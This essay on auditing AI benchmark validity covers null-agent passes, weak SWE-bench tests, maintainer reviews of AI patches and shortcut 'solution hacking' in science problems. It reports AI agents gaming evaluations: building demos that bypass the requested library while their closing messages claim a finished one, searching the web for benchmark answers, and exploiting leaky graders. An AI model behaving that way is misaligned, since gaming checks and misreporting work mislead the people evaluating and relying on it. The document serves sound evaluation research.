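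The scoring of τ-bench is also inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues use the silent airline agent as their main example of a task-validity failure, yet they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and deduct the points under outcome validity. Outcome validity seems to be the right category, since the grader passed an agent that gave the customer no answer and so had not done the task. But WebArena loses a task-validity point because a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of its tasks. By that standard τ-bench should have lost one too, which would bring the number of benchmarks with task-validity flaws to eight.

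One of the reporting checks is whether the developers published results for a trivial agent. Nine of the ten benchmarks failed it. GAIA passed because its developers had reported how well a search engine did.

### Faults in the other benchmarks

The study also measured how much some other faults distorted scores. The most extreme case was SWE-Lancer, which didn't fully isolate agents from the material used to grade them, so an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs.

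In KernelBench, a model writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and the grader compares their output with that of a reference program on random inputs. The inputs varied in their numbers but not in their shape or memory layout. In some tasks, changing the numbers didn't change the correct output. One task takes the mean of a softmax, which turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive shares that add up to 1. The mean is always $1/n$, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns $1/n$ passes the test.

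To measure the effect, the researchers used the language model o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of generated kernels and write tests for them. They checked the new tests by hand and ran them on a published collection of kernels from another AI system. The share of kernels that the original grader had marked correct was about 31 percentage points too high. The figure might differ for another system's kernels. Some of the failures are errors only if kernels are supposed to work on shapes and layouts that the original tests never used.

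In WebArena, agents find information or make changes on websites. Some requests are impossible to fulfil, so the right answer is "N/A", but the language model that grades replies accepted an empty reply too. It also misgraded replies that weren't empty. For example, an agent was asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The grader accepted its answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53 minutes, although the reference answer was 63. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's grading faults raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

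OSWorld had the opposite problem. Of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, 13 no longer worked because the websites had changed since the developers wrote the graders. The researchers report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, a computer-use agent, by 28 percentage points in that section. Since 13 of 46 is 28%, the figure is right only if UI-TARS would have passed all 13 broken tasks. Running a reference solution can reveal this kind of fault, but running a null agent can't, because it fails the broken tasks along with the sound ones.

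The grader for BIRD, a benchmark where models turn questions into database queries, could also reject good queries. One item asks for the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns just one, but the grader expects a single result. SWE-bench Verified lost half its outcome-validity marks because its developers hadn't measured the quality of its tests.

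Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known vulnerabilities. For one type of attack, the grader checked for a sign that an agent had attempted it but not whether it had worked, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another type, agents passed trial runs so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found and fixed one, and success rates fell by 10%.

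### Repairs and what they missed

In July 2025 the team behind OSWorld released a corrected version. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months on some 300 reported problems, although the team had put more than 400 hours into checking the tasks before the original release. They mostly changed the graders rather than the tasks. Some graders that had depended on a web page's internal structure now check its address, which changes less often. Tasks on live websites can still break, so the team marked the ones most at risk.

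Some of the tasks labelled impossible were possible. One was to change the background of VS Code, a program for editing code, which an agent could do by installing an extension. An agent passes such a task if it gives up and fails if it makes the change. Epoch AI warns that repairing tasks by continually changing their instructions makes scores from different dates hard to compare.

*WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks. It replaces substring matching with comparisons suited to each type of answer, and it checks the website's stored data when a task is supposed to change it. According to ServiceNow's documentation for the benchmark, an agent must also state what kind of operation it performed and choose a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of "N/A". An empty reply therefore no longer meets the requirements. An agent that always chose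 the same operation and status might still pass a few tasks, so the fixed-answer test is still worth running.

The airline tasks have fared worse. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, can check the database, the agent's actions and what the agent tells the customer, and this last check could distinguish a refusal from silence. But when Zhang and colleagues tested the benchmark in 2026, they found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. Only one of these requires any text from the agent, and doing nothing got full marks on the other 23. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports 50 airline tasks and notes that a March 2026 release edited some of them but kept the same two checks, on the database and the required text. If Zhang and colleagues tested all 50, an agent can now pass 46% of them by doing nothing, up from 38% in the original.

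Requiring an explicit refusal would deny credit to an agent that says nothing, but not to one that refuses every request. To catch that agent too, the benchmark could pair tasks the way PrimeVul pairs vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. It could present the same refund request twice, once for a refundable ticket and once for a non-refundable one, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly.

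### Whose intent matters

Passes by an agent that returns nothing distort the score as much as deliberate cheating would, even though the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. In a November 2025 article on models that cheat in evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute, counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended, even if the model broke no stated rule and didn't understand that the solution was unwanted.

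This is the right definition for judging validity. Suppose three agents leave the refund customer without a reply. One crashed, one misread the request, and one worked out that silence would pass. All three leave the database in the same state and pass, but none has shown that it can apply the airline's policy. An agent's intent would matter to someone deciding whether to trust it with real customers, but it doesn't change what we can conclude from the score. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue.

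The definition also covers cases where a model may have broken no rule it was given. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models using web search to find the answers to benchmark questions. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. A model that is allowed to search may have been given no indication that the evaluator wanted it to work out the answers itself. Its score still isn't comparable with that of a model that worked them out, and ranking the two would penalize the model that did what the evaluator wanted.

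Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have reported getting near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. Null agents don't look for loopholes, so a benchmark on which they all score zero could still be exploited by an agent that does.

### Almost finishing the work

A benchmark can still have ordinary grading errors even if an agent that does nothing scores zero. On BIRD, such an agent scores 0%, yet a check of about 500 items found that nearly 12% of the reference queries were wrong.

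Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors using near misses, which are reference solutions with one step removed or one value changed slightly so that they should fail. They tested 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. In 33 of them, the grader accepted at least one near miss even though it rejected an agent that did nothing. On those 33 tasks, the grader caught only 53% of the near misses on average.

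## Checking whether passing code is correct and usable

An agent that does nothing fails every item in SWE-bench Verified, so every pass comes from some change to the code. The change can still be wrong, or it can work but be so badly written that the project's maintainers would reject it. An auditor has to examine the patches that passed to find these problems.

### Why tests accept wrong programs

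Suppose a solver rewrites the faulty `median` function like this:

```python
def median(values):
    n = len(values)
    middle = n // 2
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return sorted(values)[middle]
    return (values[middle - 1] + values[middle]) / 2
```

The function passes both hidden tests, which use the list 5, 1, 3, whose median is 3, and the list 1, 2, 3, 4, whose median is 2.5. But for 4, 1, 3, 2 it returns 2 instead of 2.5, because it sorts only lists with an odd number of entries. The tests missed this bug because their only even-length list was already in order. Measuring line coverage wouldn't have revealed the gap, since the two tests run every line.

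A test checks a program's output on only one input, so some wrong program will pass any finite set of tests. How many real mistakes the tests miss depends on which inputs they use. If a program is wrong on a share $q$ of inputs, $k$ random inputs will all miss the fault with probability $(1-q)^k$. The function above is wrong for 16 of the 24 possible orders of 1, 2, 3, 4, so testing it on three of these orders chosen at random would expose the fault about 96% of the time. A program that fails on one input in a thousand would pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time.

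EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates new test inputs for HumanEval, an early benchmark in which models write single short functions. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that EvalPlus changes existing inputs while keeping their type, for instance by removing or repeating an item in a list. Repeating the 1 in the list 5, 1, 3 gives 5, 1, 1, 3, for which the function above returns 1 instead of 2. The reference solution supplies the right answer, so nobody has to work it out by hand.

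Adding tests is harder for SWE-bench because a repair may involve several files that depend on one another, and EvalPlus has no method for choosing where in a large project the new tests belong.

### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

SWE-bench could be improved without writing new tests, by running all of each project's existing test files. Its grader runs only the test files that the original programmer changed along with the fix, but a patch can break code that other files test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the projects' test files on 877 patches from three leading systems of the time, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified.

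They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the gold patch passed. To weed out unreliable tests, they ran each one 20 times on the gold patch. They also ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as spaces at the end of a line.

| System | Original score | Passing patches that fail other project tests | Score without them | Passing patches that behave differently from the gold patch |
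|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 26 of 311 | 57.0% | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 23 of 301 | 55.6% | 97 |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 19 of 265 | 49.2% | 72 |

On average, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong, and removing them lowered the scores by 4.5 percentage points. In one Django item, the patch had to encode session data in an older format when a certain setting was on. CodeStory's patch passed the item's tests but failed another test, which checked that Django's existing function for decoding that format worked with the encoded data. This part of the study is hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the gold patches pass them.

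### Searching for differences from the gold patch

A patch can pass all of a project's tests and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find tests on which a passing patch and the gold patch behave differently.

PatchDiff first runs the project's tests and records which functions call which. It then picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that contain or lead to code changed by either patch, preferring those closest to the change. For each function, the language model GPT-4o mini receives both patches and the relevant code, and writes ten test files meant to pass under one patch and fail under the other. If a file fails to separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model gets two rounds to repair it. PatchDiff then runs each promising test 20 times under each patch and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails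 at least once.

One item it exposed comes from sympy. A user reports that when sympy's automatic evaluation is off, creating the point (1, 2) crashes with a message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The gold patch corrects the faulty check for imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so the crash disappears and the patch passes. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with the imaginary coordinate $i$. The gold patch correctly rejects the point, but CodeStory's patch accepts it.

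PatchDiff found such differences in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. More than four fifths of these had passed all the developers' tests. Wang and colleagues read 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and another six fixed it only for some inputs.

If the rest of the 260 patches resemble the 77, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Adding the 23 wrong patches that only the developers' tests caught gives 97 out of 877, or 11%. With sampling error, the share could be anywhere from about 9% to 14%, and it would rise to about 31% if all the undecided patches were wrong too. Wang and colleagues estimate that wrong patches inflated the scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (6.2 in their abstract).

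### When only the gold patch can pass

PatchDiff's tests show only that two patches behave differently, and the issue may allow both behaviours. Adding all of these tests to SWE-bench Verified, so that only the gold patch's behaviour is accepted, would stop incorrect patches from passing but would also fail correct patches that behave differently.

In one item from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, users couldn't save a figure because Python couldn't store its canvas, the component that displays it. CodeStory's patch uses a common fix and leaves the canvas empty when someone reloads the figure, while the gold patch keeps the canvas available. The issue doesn't specify what should happen to the canvas, so a test that required it to be available would fail solvers for not guessing the maintainers' preference.

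About two thirds of the patches that Wang and colleagues read are undecided for reasons like this, so the objection is serious. But it doesn't weaken their case against the 22 patches they judged wrong, because for those they could point to a requirement in the issue or to existing behaviour that the patch broke. An auditor should require the same justification for every new test before adding it to the suite.

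In UTBoost, a method Yu and colleagues developed, GPT-4o reads the issue and the project, chooses the file, function and lines where new tests belong, and writes them. If the gold patch and an agent's patch get different results on these tests, two of the researchers read the code and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

In an item from seaborn, another charting library, a function that fits a curve to pairs of numbers had to handle missing values. An IBM agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length. The patch passed the original test, which removes values from both columns, but failed a new one in which only one column had a missing value.

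The new tests exposed weak test suites in 26 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. Yu and colleagues also found that the script that reads the test results misreads log entries that run over two lines. In one Django item, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Errors like this affected the list of tests for more than half the items in each subset, although most verdicts stayed the same.

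After correcting both problems, Yu and colleagues found 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly passed, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. The corrections changed 18 of 44 places in the Lite ranking and 11 of 45 in the Verified ranking. The top two systems on Verified, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%. But no system on Lite moved more than three places, so the corrections mostly affected comparisons between closely ranked systems.

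UTBoost probably missed many wrong patches. It removed six of OpenHands' passes on Verified, lowering the system's score from 53.0% to 51.8%, while the projects' existing tests had removed 19. It also can't find weak tests in items that no system has solved, because it needs a passing patch to compare with the gold patch.

### Asking the maintainers

Better tests can expose wrong behaviour, but a project may also reject a patch that behaves correctly. In August 2025, METR published a small study of this problem, using 18 tasks from two open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge.

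Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core functionality. METR estimated that each would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the original programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. Four patches are too few to generalize from, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

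In March 2026, METR published a larger study with four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from pytest and Sphinx, a documentation tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The AI-written pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

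METR put the patches in private GitHub copies of the projects and asked the maintainers to review them as they normally would, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed an automatic grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This made the review more lenient than the one in 2025.

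#### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR treats this as a measure of how much such decisions vary, and divides each model's result by it:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of items where maintainers accept the model's patch}}{\text{share of human patches they accept}}$$

A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore gets 34/68, or 50%. The scores from automatic tests stay the same because all the human patches pass the tests.

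After this adjustment, the models' pass rate on the tests was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate among maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for variation in their decisions.

The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Based on METR's two averages, the gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

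METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 items, and they accepted a patch for only one item. Correcting for this rate barely changed the results. However, METR hadn't chosen the patches at random, and even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 16%.

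#### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The gap therefore includes both wrong code that better tests might have caught and working code that the maintainers didn't want.

The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more items than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more faults in the main functionality of its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures, and more of its patches passed the tests but fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

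Strict standards for final details don't explain the whole gap. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable, and rated about 85% of the human patches at 80% or more. When METR counted any patch above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores.

METR also checked whether the gap was growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the 5% level. When only models that were the best at their release were included, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls the evidence weak, and it is too weak to support a forecast.

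#### What the gap leaves out

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the maintainers comment on it. METR doesn't claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The study therefore measures how often a first draft is good enough, but not how much work the rest would need.

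The study also covers only three projects, one benchmark and one scaffold. The gap varied from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. The issues were old, and maintainers may have recognised human patches that their projects had already merged. If so, they may have accepted more of those patches than they otherwise would have, making the models look worse after the adjustment. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and today's agents may do better.

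### A library that nobody used

A test suite can also measure behaviour accurately without showing whether the agent built what someone asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working data table written with React, a toolkit for building web pages. The agents had to rebuild it as a library for Angular, a different toolkit, so that other programmers could use the table in their own applications.

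The researchers graded the results with 222 hidden tests of behaviour, such as whether a click sorts a column. These tests require a page to click on, so the researchers ran them on a small demonstration application that was supposed to use the library. The original React table passed all 222.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, each made three attempts under three conditions. In the first, they had no access to the tests. In the second, they could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code, and their instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal. In the third, they had the same access without that warning and with less guidance on how to work.

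Ma and colleagues then inspected four features of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a feature as bypassed if the demonstration's own code handled it, either because the library lacked that feature or because the demonstration never used the library's version.

| Access to the tests | Claude: tests passed in each run | Claude: parts bypassed | GPT: tests passed in each run | GPT: parts bypassed |
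|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Could run them, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Could run them, without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

To confirm that a library was unused, the researchers replaced its relevant code with code that did nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demonstration contained its own copy of the resizing code. The same change to a library that Claude had properly connected made 12 of the 29 tests fail. In all 12 cases where a library part existed but the demonstration bypassed it, disabling that part made no difference.

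The scores would mislead anyone choosing between these runs. One GPT run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although its closing message listed the components of a finished library. The GPT run that passed 161 tests delivered a real library, but its agent never ran the tests, although it could have.

This is a serious failure of outcome validity, even though every test checked the behaviour correctly, because the task was to build a library. Ma and colleagues could have caught it by running the tests on a demonstration application they wrote themselves. They did write such applications to score the runs in which agents had no access to the tests, since those agents hadn't built any. Some of the lower scores in those runs may come from how the researchers connected the libraries to the applications.

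The study covers only 18 runs of one task, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. It doesn't apply directly to SWE-bench, because agents can't run the hidden tests while they work. It is more relevant when an agent can keep running the final checks until they pass. An auditor can use the same method on other benchmarks by disabling what the agent was supposed to build and checking whether the score falls.

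### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the code

FrontierCode tries to build maintainers' judgement into its grading. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

For every task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and decides which are *blockers*, faults that would stop a merge. The grader checks them in several ways:

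| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests |
| Behaviour where many designs are possible | A language model adapts the tests or the code to the solution's names and wording, then the tests run |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Formatting and damage to other code | Runs the project's own commands |
| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines the patch may change |
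| Code quality | A language model reviews the patch against written instructions |

A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it gets a weighted score for all the criteria it meets, including less important ones such as readability. Since no patch can score more than 100%, the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the average score. An average score of 45% therefore doesn't mean a maintainer would reject 55% of the patches.

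The developers also tried to prevent both kinds of grading error. Each task's author tried to get a deliberately bad solution past the grader, then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference to see whether the grader would reject it. Adapting the tests to the solution reduces the false failures over names and wording that ordinary hidden tests often cause. However, a model that edits the tests or the code could also hide a real fault. Cognition reports 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of repository tasks, but it keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check that figure.

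#### Current scores

FrontierCode 2.0 followed in October 2026, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the new version and the previous one, each at the reasoning setting where it did best:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
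| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page notes that the version 1.1 scores cover that version's 100 hardest tasks, and that Cognition gives a run zero if it unfairly used the internet to find solutions.

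Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells SWE-2, one of the models in the table. The results show no sign that version 2.0 favours SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth. Cognition used the older version to present SWE-2 at launch and may also have used it to guide development, which could explain part of the fall. The tasks in version 2.0 are also larger, and SWE-2 may be worse at larger tasks.

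Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a bug in one function when the same bug exists in a related one, and the agent should fix both. A maintainer would reasonably expect this, but the request doesn't state it. Missing such a requirement is a real fault only if a competent programmer could infer it from the request and the existing code. By contrast, nothing in the scikit-learn issue about the `copy` argument would have led a solver to the exact warning that the hidden test required.

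#### Is mergeability the same skill as correctness?

Code can be correct without being fit to merge. In one FrontierCode task, the agent must create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current behaviour could detect the difference. But if a programmer later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, only the first line of those warnings would go to the new place, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

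Merged code can also be wrong. Cognition started from changes that projects had already merged, but its reference solution differs from the merged one in 80% of the version 2.0 tasks. Some of these differences may not be bug fixes, but in its reviews Cognition often found edge cases that the merged code handled badly, and in one it found a security flaw. METR's maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. Mergeability therefore depends partly on who reviews the code and when, unlike the correctness of an output for a clearly specified input, which is the same in any project.

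The two kinds of score still tend to rise together. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives seven models' results on FrontierCode 1.1 and on Terminal-Bench 4, which uses hidden tests. Of the 21 pairs of models, 18 rank in the same order on both. But some agreement is inevitable because correctness is a blocker in FrontierCode. The sample is also small, and one of the seven models was built from another.

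The `LOG_WARNING` blocker may matter a great deal to a team that will maintain the code for years but little to a user who wants a program that works today. A single FrontierCode score can't serve both, but publishing each model's failure rates separately for behaviour, scope and code quality would let them check the ones relevant to their work.

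## Checking how correct answers in mathematics and science were reached

Items in mathematics and science rarely produce anything like a patch to inspect, and the grader usually compares only the final answer with a key. In one standard exercise, students must find the largest number $C$ for which $a + b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$. One student notes that $(\sqrt a - \sqrt b)^2$ can't be negative, rearranges this into $a + b \ge 2\sqrt{ab}$, sees that the two sides are equal when $a = b$, and concludes that $C = 2$. Another student computes $(a+b)/\sqrt{ab}$ for a few pairs, gets 2 for 1 and 1, 2.5 for 1 and 4, and about 3.3 for 1 and 9, and writes down the smallest. Both students get full marks, although the second has shown only that $C$ can't exceed 2, not that 2 works for every pair.

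*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that benchmark developers settle for short answers because checking proofs takes experts a great deal of time. But an answer that is easy for the grader to check is often easy for the solver to test too, and a model with a computer can try thousands of candidates.

### When a method counts as a shortcut

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term *solution hacking* for a correct answer whose solution replaces an essential step with a shortcut that bypasses the skill the problem was written to test. An unusual method isn't a hack if experts in the field would accept it as a way of using that skill. To apply the definition, they ask three questions about a solution:

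1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test, or only an incidental calculation?
2. Does it bypass the target skill, or is it another legitimate way of using it?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

They sort the shortcuts into five categories and a group for the rest. The last three columns give each category's share of the hacks that their automatic judge found in each subject.

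| Category | What the solver does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates without showing that the list is complete | 7.2% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula and fits or checks it | 44.0% | 65.5% | 18.8% |
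| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks that it fits | 24.7% | 11.5% | 60.1% |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

The shares are rough, since an earlier version of the judge chose the same category as a human expert for only 47.8% of the 67 solutions that both labeled as hacks.

Testing a candidate answer can be a hack in one solution and sound in another. One model had to identify a thallium salt containing 81% metal by mass. It remembered thallium sulfate, confirmed that it fits, and stopped. The answer was right, since thallium carbonate contains 87% and the nitrate 77%, but the model never ruled them out. In a similar problem, another solution first turned the data into an equation that any candidate had to satisfy, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the rivals. Ren and colleagues count this solution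 as sound.

### Six consecutive primes

Ren and colleagues' main example from mathematics is harder to judge. The problem gives a 32-digit number $N$ and asks for six consecutive primes whose product is $N$. A model calculated the sixth root of $N$ (about 200,162.3), tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave $N$. They call this a numerical search that replaced the intended derivation and say it meets all three conditions for a hack.

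It doesn't meet the third. A whole number has only one factorization into primes, so once the model has found six primes, multiplying them to get $N$ proves that the answer is correct.

The search was also less crude than it looks. Six numbers whose product is $N$ can't all be below its sixth root or all above it, so at most five runs of six consecutive primes are possible. For example, if three consecutive primes have the product 7,429, whose cube root is about 19.5, the only possible runs are 17, 19, 23 and 19, 23, 29. Multiplying them out shows that the first is correct.

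Whether the solution bypassed the target skill depends on what that skill is. If the problem's author wanted a particular argument from number theory, the search replaced it. If the aim was to find the factors, a sensible mathematician with a computer would search too, and a grader that deducted marks for it would reward a model for using a longer method. The same disagreement arose over SWE-bench issues that contain a suggested fix.

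An auditor should therefore distinguish a solution that fails to establish its answer from one that establishes it by a method the problem's author may not have wanted. The student who tried three pairs of numbers didn't establish the answer, which is a flaw whatever the problem was meant to test. The model that found the primes did, and its method matters only to someone who cites the score as evidence of skill in number theory.

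The audit does not work on recall questions, because many of them ask for a fact that nobody could derive, and remembering it is the skill they test. Ren and colleagues tried their judge on such questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions in many subjects, and it flagged 75.5% of the solutions before they adjusted it. They advise against auditing recall-based subjects this way and recommend auditing mixed benchmarks one subject at a time.

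### Measuring how common shortcuts are

Ren and colleagues had 21 specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions as a reference for their judge. Three models had written the solutions, to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each solution had one expert, who labelled it blind and later reviewed the label. The experts found hacks in 35.2% of the solutions: 45.9% in mathematics, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an early automatic judge had flagged, so these figures don't estimate how common hacks are in general. Since no two experts labelled the same solution, the study also couldn't measure how often they would have agreed.

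A panel of three language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, makes the final judgment by majority vote. Each model is given the problem and the solution but not the answer key. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% for olympiad-level problems and 37.4% for HLE problems.

This rise overstates the increase in inflated scores for two reasons. The rates include flagged solutions with wrong answers, although the definition requires a right one. Also, only strong models were given the easy problems, while the harder ones were given to weaker models too. When Ren and colleagues counted only the strongest current version of each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

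To correct a score, they use *derivation-adjusted accuracy* (DAA), which gives credit only for correct answers without a shortcut. If $C_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is correct and $H_i$ is 1 when the judge flags its solution, then

$$\text{DAA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i(1-H_i) = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - h),$$

where $h$ is the flagged share of the correct answers. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the hard problems correctly, and the judge flagged 21.0% of those answers, so its DAA is $48.1\% \times 0.79$, or 38.0%. The table shows the six most accurate of the 11 models.

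| Model | Accuracy | Flagged share of correct answers | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third and Gemini from fifth to second. But the voting rule favored Gemini, because panel members don't vote on their own solutions. The panel flagged Gemini's solutions only when both other members agreed, while two votes out of three were enough to flag GPT-5.5's. This can only lower Gemini's count of flagged solutions. Ren and colleagues chose the rule to keep models from grading themselves. Elsewhere in the study, they avoided the problem by using a single outside judge to compare successive versions of a model, and doing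 the same here would have made the ranking easier to trust.

### Are the reported rates lower bounds?

The study's error counts cover 293 of the labelled solutions:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says hack | 63 | 40 | 103 |
| Expert says sound | 32 | 158 | 190 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 221 of the 293, or 75.4%. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on 64.8%. In chemistry, the panel agrees with the experts 64.9% of the time, which is no better than the 67% it would score by never flagging anything.

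The judge flags 61% of the hacks that the experts identified. It misses 40 and wrongly flags 32 other solutions, so it flags fewer in total than the experts did. Ren and colleagues therefore conclude that all their rates are lower bounds.

This doesn't follow, because the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common hacks are. Suppose the judge always catches 61.2% of hacks and wrongly flags 16.8% of sound solutions. If the true rate is $t$, it flags a share of

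$$0.612\,t + 0.168\,(1-t).$$

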